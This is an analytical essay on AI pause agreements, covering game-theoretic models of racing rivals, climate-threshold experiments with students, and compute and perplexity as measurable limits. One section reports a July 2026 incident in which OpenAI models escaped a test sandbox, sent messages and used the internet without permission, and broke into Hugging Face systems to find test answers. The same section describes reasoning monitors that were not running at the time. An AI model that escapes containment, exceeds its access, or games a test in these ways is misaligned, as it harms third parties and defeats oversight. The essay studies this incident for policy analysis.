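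A pause that produces only a partial answer can also backfire. In another example, where e is 0.3, both states deploy their most powerful version at every stage if its risk of disaster is below about 17%, and never deploy it if the risk is above about 20%. Safety research that reduced the risk from 21% to 16% could therefore make an eventual disaster more likely, because it would lead both states to use a version they had been avoiding, an effect economists call risk compensation. If the states were going to deploy that version anyway, making it safer does reduce the overall danger. In the stopping rule, s should therefore count only answers good enough to make the technology safer after the rivals have adjusted their behavior.

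In the model, the two states agree about the size of the risks and can see how advanced each other's knowledge is, but Alder and Birch disagree about the risks. If they face the same one-in-eight chance of ending the contest, but Birch thinks deploying carries only a 0.1% risk, Birch will deploy once e exceeds 0.016. Alder, which puts the risk at 20%, would wait however much it hated to lose. Alder would gain little by waiting alone, because Birch could still cause the disaster.

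### What the July 2026 incident showed

An incident in July 2026 provides some evidence about q. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got out of their isolated test environment. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. They obtained a limited amount of private data, but the incident didn't affect OpenAI's customers or products.

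This was a serious failure of control, but people could still recover from it, so it supports the view that warnings will come before catastrophes. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" and said that capable AI agents could now take dangerous actions that no human had directed.

People were much slower to notice the warning. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent sending messages without permission and found cases of agents using the internet when they weren't supposed to. The managers who dealt with a related security problem on July 5 didn't know how significant this was, and the tests resumed. Hugging Face detected the break-in itself and disclosed it on July 16. Three days later, an alert at OpenAI prompted the investigation that traced it to OpenAI's models. OpenAI already had a system to monitor models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but it wasn't running on these tests.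 OpenAI later found that the current version of that system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face.

After that, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release, and moved staff to security and alignment, the work of making models behave as people intend. In late August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. It also began to require monitoring for all training and tests in which models at or above a certain level of ability use tools. It now has a small-scale stopping point for this work, because staff are expected to pause the activity when the most serious alerts go off, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

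Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the first security breach to feel real "viscerally". Axios reports that he later said the company might have to slow down to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities.

The incident's influence on decisions outside OpenAI is harder to show. On June 4, Anthropic had already called for a globally coordinated way to pause. On July 23, the US representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran cited the incident when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models if the government ordered it. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that the draft was dated July 13, before anyone had disclosed the break-in. The bill would also require developers to report certain dangerous events only if they happened outside structured testing, so a company might argue that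 an incident that began as a test didn't count.

Even the basic facts took time to settle. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes how Hugging Face published a technical reconstruction on July 27 and then corrected it. Axios reported that the agents had also hacked Modal Labs, a cloud computing company. Modal said nobody had compromised its platform, and according to OpenAI, the agents broke into an application that a Modal customer was running. OpenAI published its full technical report almost six weeks after Hugging Face's first disclosure.

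People disagreed even more about what to do. In August, the blogger thezvi collected some of their responses in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. Geoffrey Irving argued that nobody at a leading laboratory should be working to make AI more capable at that point. Dean Ball, who had signed the July statement on pacing, wanted a temporary slowdown to a pace still much faster than the current one, and expected things to go very well with "even moderate prudence". Samuel Hammond proposed deliberate gaps between big advances so that safety research and the rest of society could catch up. Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta demanding that they pause immediately, and said that Anthropic and Meta had reported similar escapes. The blogger was not quite ready to agree with Irving, but was less sure than two weeks earlier.

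All of these people took the incident seriously, but they didn't agree on what it required. For both sides to heed a warning, they have to accept the same limit before the danger grows. In September the big laboratories endorsed a slower pace, which was a real shift but much weaker than an agreed limit.

Even if the July incident counts as a complete success, it is only one case. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had a rough rule for such situations. If every value of q seems equally likely at first, the estimate after n successes and no failures is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). One success gives two-thirds, and it would take 48 in a row to reach 0.98. The rule is too crude for policy, and people who know a lot about AI needn't start out so ignorant. But it does show that the record is far too short to justify putting q close to 1, so anyone who does must be relying mostly on an argument about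 how AI fails.

### The case for learning through deployment

Many people who work on AI would reply that stopping takes away the experience developers need to make it safe, and they can make a strong case for this.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that laboratory tests often fail to show how a system will behave in use. Their example is a tool that hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well when its developer validated it, but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. On this view, a developer should release its systems gradually, starting where mistakes are small and easy to correct, and use what it learns to improve later systems. Safety concerns already slow the spread of AI in fields where mistakes are serious, which leaves more time to find them.

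Safety researchers also need capable systems to study. OpenAI reports that its models find more complicated ways to cheat on tasks as they become more capable, so researchers who work only with weaker models may never see the behavior they most need to understand. Better models can also help with safety work. In its first statement about the incident, OpenAI (2026) argued that security teams need advanced models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers exploit them. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, concluded that AI safety would have to be solved in the open, with access to AI for every defender.

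The investigation of the July incident partly supports this. OpenAI's researchers identified several causes, including agents that kept trying to solve apparently impossible tasks and agents that took on each other's goals. They also found that the models' tendency to break into computer systems during this kind of test could fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and controls that OpenAI uses for its public products. The researchers probably could not have learned this without running capable models.

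A broader objection is that developers and their critics both pay too much attention to what the most powerful AI systems can do. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that how quickly people and organizations change will limit AI's effects more than how quickly the technology improves. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, society can't rely only on making models safe or keeping them out of the wrong hands. It also needs resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, which they call the most neglected defense against AI risks. Better protection for computer networks and better preparation for epidemics, for example, would help no matter which company or country built the AI involved, whereas a stopping point restrains only the companies and countries that accept it.

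Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing down can provide valuable time. But they think it becomes harmful when preserving the status quo becomes a goal in itself, as with resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they want to test it. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced. If open-ended research stays difficult for AI, dangerous abilities may arrive more slowly, leaving more time for warnings.

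In the stopping rule, gradual deployment raises q, resilience reduces L, and s falls if safety research depends on building more capable systems. Each of these changes makes a pause less attractive, as does a higher estimate of the downside of delay. Someone who accepts the whole case could reasonably oppose a halt without thinking that AI is harmless.

The argument about gradual deployment is strongest for failures that appear after release. But the model mainly responsible for the July incident was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. A company has already trained and tested a system by the time it considers how gradually to deploy it. It could also test more gradually, with stricter isolation and better monitoring, as OpenAI is now trying to do. This would make learning by building safer, but it depends on the developer choosing to go slowly when its rivals may not.

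Researchers could also keep using existing systems during a halt. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, has listed work that slower development could make time for, including better methods of understanding what happens inside models, more practice for independent auditors and close study of individual incidents. Researchers could do much of this with today's most capable models. During its pause, OpenAI tested the security of its research systems and ran smaller training experiments to see how its models behaved. This is some evidence that s is above zero, but it doesn't show that researchers could answer the hardest questions about the next system without building it.

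The main disagreement is whether failures of less capable AI resemble the ones that would matter most. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive many of the disasters that AI might cause, including terrible ones. They make an exception for systems that could permanently disempower people, and they expect the hardest problems in controlling AI to appear only when people could no longer recover from a failure. If so, q could be high for most kinds of harm and still be close to zero for the kind that matters most.

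The July incident provides evidence for both sides. It weakens the idea that failures of control will stay hidden until it is too late, because these agents evaded their restrictions and worked together while people could still stop them. But the agents wrote down much of their reasoning, left messages that investigators could read, and caused an outage that drew attention to them. A more capable system that was trying to avoid correction might leave much less evidence. OpenAI is training its models to avoid the kinds of behavior it found, and acknowledges that future incidents may be different.

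Resilience depends on people being able to respond. It would help a great deal against a cyberattack or an engineered virus, but much less against a system that could disable the institutions meant to stop it. Someone who would put resilience first could therefore still want rivals to agree on a stopping point for systems that might be able to disable those institutions.

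## How shared uncertainty helps and hurts a bargain

Alder and Birch would have to negotiate without knowing which of them will be ahead when a stopping point takes effect, or how capable a system must be before it becomes dangerous. It can be easier for them to agree when neither knows who will be ahead. But uncertainty about where the danger begins gives each of them a reason to press on, even when both would be better off stopping.

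### A pact between equals

Suppose the winner of a race between the two companies gains 10 and the loser gains nothing. The race also has a 30% chance of ending in a disaster, which costs each of them 10. They could instead sign a pact to develop AI slowly, which would avoid the disaster and be worth 3 to each. Assume for now that both would keep to whatever they signed.

If the companies are evenly matched, each has a 35% chance of winning a race that ends safely. Racing is worth 0.35 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 0.5 to each, so both prefer the pact.

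Suppose Birch has a 90% chance of winning any race that ends safely. Racing is then worth 0.63 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 3.3 to Birch, more than the 3 it would get from the pact, so it refuses to sign. Alder expects to lose 2.3 from the race. Because the pact is worth 6 to the two companies together and the race only 1, Alder can afford to pay Birch to sign. Any payment between 0.3 and 5.3 leaves both better off than racing.

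Alder could compensate Birch with computing power or a share of future profits, or by letting it finish its current model first. But a range this wide gives them plenty to argue about, and Birch has the usual reason to exaggerate its lead.

Birch's lead matters only when the risk of disaster is neither very low nor very high. On these numbers, even companies with equal chances of winning would rather race if the risk is below about 13%. Above about 32%, even a company with a 90% chance of winning would rather sign the pact. Between those figures, evenly matched companies sign, but a company with a strong lead refuses unless it is paid.

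### The veil of uncertainty

Alder and Birch may be able to avoid this problem by signing early. Suppose both expect that within a year one of them will have a 90% chance of winning, but neither can tell which. For each company, racing is equally likely to be worth 3.3 or −2.3, an average of 0.5, so both sign. If they wait a year, whichever company is ahead will refuse. Unless they can then agree on a payment, they will be 5 worse off in total for having learned who is ahead, even though the information is accurate.

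The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan called this kind of ignorance a veil of uncertainty. The philosopher John Rawls had earlier asked what principles of justice people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. That was a thought experiment, since real negotiators know who they are. But they may not know how a rule will affect them, especially if it covers many cases and lasts a long time. A dairy farmer will probably oppose a cut in the support price of milk. The same farmer might accept a rule that stops the government from interfering with any prices, because its effect on the farm is much harder to predict.

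This suggests that a stopping point may be easier to agree on if it applies for a long time. If the clause covers only the next generation of models, the companies can probably guess which of them would have to stop. If it covers every frontier model for the next ten years, today's leader may later need protection from a rival's system. People who can't tell how a rule will affect them also have good reason to avoid the options with the worst outcomes, which should favor a pact against disaster. Still, Econlib's *Rules for Non-Radicals*, a review of Brennan and Buchanan's book, leaves open whether this uncertainty is enough to make everyone agree.

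The veil of uncertainty matters more between states than within them, because a state can usually stay out of an agreement it dislikes. *The politics of international regime formation* (Young 1989) draws on Brennan and Buchanan to explain why states set up joint arrangements for some cross-border problems but not for others that look similar. It treats the process as bargaining over institutions, in which the parties choose rules they will have to live with.

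Economists have built shared uncertainty into formal models of environmental treaties. In 1998, Seong-lin Na and Hyun Song Shin modeled three countries that would each benefit by a different amount from cutting pollution. The countries did better on average if they negotiated before they knew who would benefit most. If they waited until they knew, a country with little to gain might stay out. Charles Kolstad and Alistair Ulph later found that the prospect of learning about climate damage usually reduced what a treaty could achieve.

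In 2013, Michael Finus and Pedro Pintassilgo narrowed that conclusion. In their analysis, learning does the most harm when it reveals how a treaty's benefits will be divided among countries. Well-designed payments between countries can reduce the harm.

### When learning helps

Alder and Birch can gain from news that affects both of them in the same way. Suppose they are evenly matched, and the risk of disaster is equally likely to be 10% or 50%. A safety test will reveal which. If they sign an unconditional pact today, each gets 3. If they wait for the test and the risk is 10%, racing is worth 3.5 to each, so both would rather race than sign. If the risk is 50%, racing is worth −2.5, so both would sign and get 3. By waiting, each can therefore expect the average of 3.5 and 3, or 3.25.

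The companies could get the same 3.25 without waiting by signing a pact today that takes effect only if the test shows the higher risk. This is a good argument for if-then commitments between rivals, because the companies can settle the terms while neither knows who will be ahead and still use what they learn about the danger. In this example, even a strong leader would sign after a result of 50%, so signing early helps most when the test might show an intermediate risk.

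In practice, it may be hard to learn about the danger without also learning who is ahead. Alder and Birch would learn both if they waited for tests of an early version of Birch's system.

### How knowing the score can raise the risk

Knowing who is ahead can be dangerous even when nobody is negotiating. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams racing to build the first very powerful AI, where each team can go faster by taking fewer precautions. In the model, the danger increases as the teams know more about each other's abilities.

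A two-team version of the model shows why. Each team has an ability between 0 and 2, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of precautions between 0 and 1. A team's speed is its ability minus its precautions, and the faster team wins. The winner's level of precautions is also the chance that its system is safe, so disaster is certain at 0 and impossible at 1. Each team wants only to win safely and considers losing as bad as a disaster.

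Suppose first that neither team knows its own ability or the other's. If both take full precautions, each has a 50% chance of winning safely. A team that cuts its precautions to 0.9 raises its chance of winning to about 55%, but only 90% of those wins are safe, so its chance of a safe win falls to 49.4%. Neither team gains by cutting, so both keep full precautions and there is no disaster.

Now suppose both teams can see that one of them is ahead by 0.1. If the leader takes full precautions, the other team can overtake it by cutting its own to just below 0.9. The leader can prevent this by cutting too, but the other team can then cut further. The leader is secure only when its precautions are down to 0.1, because the other team then can't overtake it even by taking none. That leaves a 90% chance of disaster. If the lead is 1 or more, the leader can take full precautions and still win. Averaged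 over all possible leads, the chance of disaster is about 42%, compared with zero when the teams knew nothing.

The increase is this large partly because the teams hate losing so much. If they minded losing less than a disaster, the leader wouldn't have to cut so far. The example still casts some doubt on Kreps's hope that openness will make the approach to AGI safer. If rivals publish their test results and don't reach a deal, the leader knows exactly how close the competition is.

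*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that decide at the same time whether to race toward superintelligence or pause to make it safe. It defines superintelligence as AI that greatly exceeds human performance at almost all economically relevant work. A state that races while its rival pauses is more likely to win, but a winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control of its system. The model also includes uncertainty about the technology, which makes a lead less likely to guarantee victory.

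Suppose the two states are evenly matched and the winner takes everything. The paper's formulas imply that, at the lower of two uncertainty settings, each state will pause alongside the other only if losing control is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. When uncertainty doubles, that figure falls to about 0.8, because racing does less to improve a state's chances. Roussel and colleagues expect that uncertainty about who is ahead would also make a pause easier to sustain, but they haven't modeled it.

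If one state has a 90% chance of winning when both pause, the weaker state objects, whereas in the pact between Alder and Birch the leader refused. At the lower level of uncertainty, the leader will join a mutual pause however small the harm from losing control, while the weaker state will join only if that harm is at least about 3.7 times the value of a safe win.

The two results differ because the deals treat the leader differently. Alder and Birch's pact gives both companies the same amount, which removes the benefit of being ahead. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a pause preserves the leader's advantage, so the weaker state has more to gain by racing. A halt that keeps everyone's relative position will therefore appeal to whoever expects to be ahead, while one that shares the benefits equally will appeal to whoever expects to be behind. A company that can't tell whether it will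 be ahead or behind has less reason to object to either kind of halt.

### A danger level that everyone can see

The companies' ignorance about the danger level has a quite different effect. Suppose each step of AI progress earns 1 for the company that takes it, and advances spread so quickly that a step by either company brings both closer to the danger level. Each company can take up to 40 more steps, and each loses 50 if they reach the danger level.

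If both companies know exactly where the danger level is, they can go almost up to it and stop. A company that crossed it alone would earn at most 40 and lose 50, so neither needs the threat of a penalty to stop, but each needs to be confident that the other will. If Birch is going to cross anyway, Alder will suffer the disaster whatever it does, and might as well take its own steps. Game theorists call this a coordination game. Choosing which side of the road to drive on is another example, since everyone is content with the rule as long as others follow it.

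Now suppose the danger level is equally likely to be at any of the next 80 steps. Each step adds one-eightieth to the chance of disaster, which lowers each company's expected payoff by 50 ÷ 80 = 0.625. The company taking the step earns 1, so it goes ahead. Together, the companies lose 1.25 for every 1 that either of them earns, so they would do best to stop at once, but they are back in the prisoner's dilemma. Each takes all 40 of its steps, the disaster is certain, and each ends up with 40 − 50 = −10.

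Whether the companies stop at the start of the range depends on its width. With a range of 50 steps, a company's own expected loss from a step equals the 1 it earns. If research narrowed the range to 40 steps, that expected loss would rise to 1.25, and each company would stop at the start of the range as long as the other did.

*Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) developed this theory for climate change, where a certain amount of warming might set off an abrupt catastrophe. If countries know where the threshold is, the fear of crossing it can keep them in an agreement. If they don't, a country that cuts its emissions a little less raises everyone's risk only slightly and bears only its own share of the added risk.

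A known threshold doesn't always solve the problem. In one of Barrett's examples, 20 countries know exactly how far they must cut emissions to avoid a catastrophe. As a group, they gain from avoiding it if it would cost each of them at least 50. But a country that expects all the others to do their part will do its own only if the catastrophe would cost it at least 421. Between those two figures, the group would gain from making the cuts, but each country is still tempted to save its money.

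Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be matters much less. A country that cares about average outcomes can plan around the average loss, and it still faces the full loss if it crosses a known line. This suggests that AI rivals could stop at a known danger level without agreeing on exactly what would happen beyond it, as long as each expected a large enough loss.

### Testing the theory with students

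Manfred Milinski and colleagues ran an early version of this game in 2008. They gave six students €40 each and had them contribute €0, €2 or €4 to a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, the students kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, each student had a 90% chance of losing all their remaining money. An equal share of the target was €20, and a student who gave nothing in a group that failed could expect to keep only €4. Even so, only five of the ten groups reached the target. When the chance of losing everything was 50%, one group in ten succeeded, and at 10% none did.

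Barrett thinks the groups failed mainly because the students weren't allowed to communicate. The game has a known threshold, so a treaty should be enough to solve it. Suppose all six players sign a treaty to contribute €20 each. If one drops out, the other five can reduce their total contribution to €84. The dropout must then pay the missing €36 or let the group fail, and can expect to end up with about €4 either way. Since staying leaves each player with €20, nobody gains by leaving.

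In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Barrett and the economist Astrid Dannenberg then tested what happens when groups of ten players can communicate but don't know where the threshold is. Groups that knew the threshold usually avoided the catastrophe, and uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference. When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, cooperation collapsed.

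Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, looked for the dividing line. They put 500 students into 50 groups of ten and gave each student €11 to spend on poker chips, which stood for cuts in emissions. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and up to ten more at €1. Every chip earned €0.05 for each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold required, each member lost €15 from a separate €20 that they couldn't spend on chips.

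The threshold averaged 150 chips in every version of the game, and only the range around it changed. A student who holds back one expensive chip saves €0.95, its price minus the €0.05 it would have earned. If the range is 10 chips wide, holding back that chip raises the chance of losing €15 by 10 percentage points, for an expected loss of €1.50. If the range is 20 chips wide, the expected loss is only €0.75. Holding back a chip therefore saves money on average only when the range is wider than about 15.8 chips.

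Before buying, the students proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount of their own. Neither was binding. Each range had ten groups. The results changed abruptly near the predicted line.

| Threshold (chips) | Groups that removed all risk of catastrophe | Students who gave at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
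| 135–165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The six groups that fell short in the 145–155 version still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the catastrophe. Every group in the 140–160 version suffered it, although that range was only ten chips wider.

Those groups could have succeeded. If each student had bought 16 chips, the group would have reached 160 and everyone would have gone home with €32. If they had all bought only their cheap chips, each would have gone home with €20. Full cooperation was better for everyone, but each student could do a little better still by leaving the last few chips to others.

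### Warnings that arrive halfway

AI developers may learn more about the danger level as they approach it. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested whether this kind of early warning would restore cooperation. In Australia, they put 240 people into groups of six, gave each person $40 and had them play ten rounds toward a group target. Members of groups that missed the target lost 90% of their remaining money.

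Some groups knew the target was $120, while the others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Halfway through, the researchers narrowed the range without warning for some of the uncertain groups, either to $84–$156 or to $108–$132. They then calculated each group's chance of avoiding catastrophe from the amount it had contributed.

The chance averaged 90% when groups knew the target and 42% when they faced the full range throughout. The wider warning made no useful difference, with the chance at 38%. After the narrower warning it was 61%, and groups contributed clearly more in the second half of the game than they did without a warning. But with only ten groups of each kind, the difference between 61% and 42% could easily be random variation.

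Most of the groups that received the narrower warning also gave too little to remove all the risk. That would have taken $132, or $22 each. On average they gave about $124, and only two of the ten groups reached $132. Their proposals clustered around $120, the middle of the range, which still left an even chance of disaster. Two rivals who agree to stop at their best estimate of AI's danger level would make the same mistake.

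Even the widest range in these experiments is more precise than anything AI developers have. The students knew the lowest and highest possible thresholds and that every value in between was equally likely, whereas nobody knows the odds for AI. Researchers have also run games in which players don't know the odds. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reports that groups do worse without known odds in some studies, while others find no significant difference.

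An uncertain threshold may still be better than none. Barrett and Dannenberg (2013) compared groups facing an uncertain catastrophe with groups facing only gradual damage, and found that the threat of catastrophe led to more cooperation, though still not enough.

### Can an agreed line replace an unknown one?

If nobody knows where the danger level is, perhaps Alder and Birch can choose a line and treat it as the edge. The economist Thomas Schelling showed that people can be surprisingly good at choosing the same thing. He asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if they had arranged nothing and couldn't communicate. Many chose Grand Central Station, and most chose noon. Schelling called such answers focal points because they stand out enough for each person to expect the other to pick them.

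States did something similar with the climate in 2009, when governments meeting in Copenhagen agreed that warming should stay below 2°C. Hurlstone and colleagues point out that there is no scientific consensus that the danger starts at 2°C, but the round number gave governments something to agree on. AI developers could likewise settle on a limit that is easy to state and recognise, without first resolving their disagreement about where the danger starts.

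But a focal point helps people only when each of them wants to do what the others are doing. The travelers in New York both want to meet. In the example with an 80-step range, Birch earns 1 from each further step and expects to lose only 0.625. Writing down a line where both companies agree to stop doesn't change either number, so Birch still gains by going further.

The pledges in the experiments show the same limitation. When the students knew the threshold, they had good reason to buy the chips they had promised, and nearly all did. When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, more than four-fifths bought fewer than they had pledged. In a questionnaire after the game, students who faced a wide range said they had used their proposals and pledges mostly to get others to contribute more.

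Communication is much more useful when the threshold is known. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment by Alessandro Tavoni and others in which a computer made half of each six-person group contribute the maximum for three rounds while the other half gave nothing, which left the second half much richer. Without communication, the rich players kept giving less, and groups often failed. Groups were much more likely to succeed when players could announce what they intended to give, because the rich could signal that they would make up the difference and the poor could choose to trust them. In an experiment by Milinski and others, an interim target halfway through the game also helped a little.

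An agreed line can replace an unknown danger level only if crossing it has a consequence that both companies can predict. Suppose Alder will go back to work as soon as it sees Birch cross the line. Birch must then choose between stopping, which leaves it with 0, and starting a race that leaves both companies with −10. This gives Birch a reason to stop at the line even though nobody knows where the danger level is. Alder's threat is also believable, because each further step would be in Alder's own interest.

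This works only if Alder can see that Birch has crossed, and it protects everyone by threatening to make the disaster more likely. Barrett jokes that countries could solve the climate problem by building a doomsday machine that went off at a chosen level of greenhouse gases. Barrett actually recommends penalties that don't depend on where the threshold is, such as those in the Montreal Protocol. That treaty protects the ozone layer partly by restricting trade with countries that stay out, so each country has a reason to join once most others have.

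The students in the 2014 experiment couldn't use threats like these. They bought their chips in a single round, so nobody could respond to a broken pledge. In the ten-round game, players could see who was falling behind and change their own contributions. Under the widest range, groups in that game had a 42% chance of escaping, compared with almost none in the single-round game. The games differ in other ways too, but the gap is what we would expect if the chance to respond makes promises easier to keep.

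### What student games leave out

These experiments are a good test of whether people respond to the incentives the theory describes, but they are weaker evidence about what companies or states would do. The students played anonymously for a few tens of euros or dollars, whereas a government can inspect a rival, punish it, or link one agreement to another. A government may also face voters or generals who won't let it stop.

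Governments and companies also act through representatives, and people may behave differently when they decide for others. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues, 2016), players could keep or vote out the representatives who contributed on their behalf. The players chose representatives who gave less than their share and pressured the other groups to make up the difference. This tactic could help a group of states reach a target, but it could also wreck an agreement if several states tried it at once.

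The experimenters gave everyone in a group the same information about the threshold and the loss. Alder and Birch don't start with shared beliefs about these. If Birch thinks there is almost no danger for many steps to come, narrowing Alder's estimate won't change what Birch does.

Careful AI developers may also be less able to make up for a careless one. In the climate games, contributions add up, so five careful players can make up for a careless one by giving more, but Alder can't make up for Birch's next system by training fewer of its own. If one developer can reach the danger level alone, an agreement has to include every developer that is close to doing so. But there may be only a handful of them, and they may find it easier to watch and respond to one another than ten anonymous students did.

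## What rivals could measure to know the line has been reached

Alder can respond to Birch crossing an agreed line only if both companies can tell that Birch has reached it. Nobody can measure danger directly, so they need a proxy. They could count the computation that goes into a model, measure how well the model predicts text, test what it can do, or track how much of their research AI is doing. The proxies that are easiest to measure tend to be the least informative about danger.

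### Counting computation

Training compute is the simplest thing for rivals to measure. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law review article, points out that a developer can estimate compute before training starts and others can verify it afterward. Universities and small companies can't afford enough compute to reach the line, so the rules would not affect them.

More compute reduces a model's prediction errors along a fairly smooth curve, but its abilities can change abruptly. Smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could do almost no arithmetic, but performance improved sharply in versions trained with about 2 × 10²² operations. Some researchers think such jumps appear because answers are scored only as right or wrong, which hides gradual progress. Even so, a company that tracked only compute would not have known to expect the improvement in arithmetic at that point.

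A fixed limit also gets weaker every year. The article cites estimates that better algorithms for language models have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, 10²⁶ operations achieve about 2.5 times as much after one year and more than six times as much after two. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's disclosures, cites the company's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, as saying that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less compute than that. A limit of 10²⁶ operations would already have missed them.

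Rivals would also have to agree on what to count. Most estimates cover only the final pretraining run, while the EU's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. Under the narrower definition, Birch could stay below a limit by moving work from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

A company can easily shift computing power between models, even when it isn't trying to evade a rule. In August 2026, OpenAI began requiring researchers to run its Astra model only in more secure environments. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week, but other models took up about 85% of that reduction. A limit on one class of model may therefore shift training to other models more than it reduces the total.

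For reasons like these, the law review article recommends using a compute threshold to decide which models deserve closer scrutiny, and updating it regularly.

### How log-perplexity works

Pachocki proposes measuring what the computation achieves. A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To score the model, researchers give it text it didn't see in training and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. They take the natural logarithm of each probability, drop the minus sign and average the results. This average is called the log-perplexity, and a lower value means better predictions. Researchers usually call it pretraining loss when they measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

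Suppose a model gave the next three tokens probabilities of 80%, 50% and 20%. The natural logarithms of these probabilities, without their minus signs, are 0.22, 0.69 and 1.61. Their average, the log-perplexity, is 0.84. Raising *e* (about 2.718) to that power gives a perplexity of 2.3, which means the model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.3 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a log-perplexity of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

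overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the figures that OpenAI released. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 on the company's main test data, and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, its models' perplexity has fallen from about 2.7 to 2.1.

That change may look small for such a large difference in ability because many tokens are easy to predict, and most models get them right. The remaining improvements come from harder tokens, such as the next step in a proof, which a model can't predict well without learning something about how proofs work.

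But a lower loss doesn't guarantee better answers. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that perplexity can favor the less accurate of two models, because it also depends on how confident they are. Suppose one model answers 18 of 20 yes-or-no questions correctly, always with 70% confidence, for a log-perplexity of 0.44. Another answers 19 correctly with 99% confidence, but on the last question it gives the correct answer a probability of only one in 10,000. Its log-perplexity is 0.47, which is worse, although it made fewer mistakes.

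### OpenAI's case for common limits

Pachocki published OpenAI's figures on November 22, 2026, and proposed that developers base common limits on them. He thinks surprising new abilities come mainly from progress in compression, which is equivalent to prediction because a program that can predict what comes next has less to store. He expects further "transformative capabilities" as models reach about 0.68 to 0.70, but he didn't propose a number for the first limit.

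Pachocki doesn't know what those abilities will be, and according to the passage Davidmanheim quotes, developers may not be testing for them. This is a good reason to watch loss, since a limit on loss doesn't require anyone to guess the dangerous ability in advance. Pachocki also expects today's main methods of checking models' behavior to become less reliable. His example of a milestone that would let developers go beyond a limit is a successor to the monitors that read models' written reasoning.

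Loss also has an advantage over compute because it falls when a developer finds a more efficient way to train. A METR researcher who posts as Tenobrus, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), considers loss much better than compute alone for this reason. Much of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from using computers more efficiently.

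But nobody knows how a given loss translates into danger. In the same collection of responses, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the risks of advanced AI, said that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. The window includes a loss of 0.693, where perplexity is 2 and the model is as uncertain as someone guessing a coin toss. That number might be memorable enough to serve as a focal point, but the same model's measured loss would change if OpenAI used different text or split it into tokens differently.

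### How quickly a gap can close

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, examined results that OpenAI had released for 13 models. All were tested on text from OpenAI's own codebase that the company had kept out of their training. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast.

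Suppose Alder and Birch agree on a limit 0.05 below their best model's current loss. They would reach it in 0.05 ÷ 0.022 = 2.3 years at the old rate, but in 0.05 ÷ 0.156 = 0.32 years, or less than four months, at the new one. At the new rate, a developer whose model has a loss of 0.76 would enter Pachocki's window in under five months and leave it about seven weeks later. If inspectors visited every six months, a company's loss could fall by 0.078 between visits, which is more than the 0.05 separating Alder and Birch from their limit.

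Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish report on METR's work, estimates the new rate at four to ten times the old one, depending on how one fits the trend. If the old rate is right, the gap of 0.05 would last about three to seven months.

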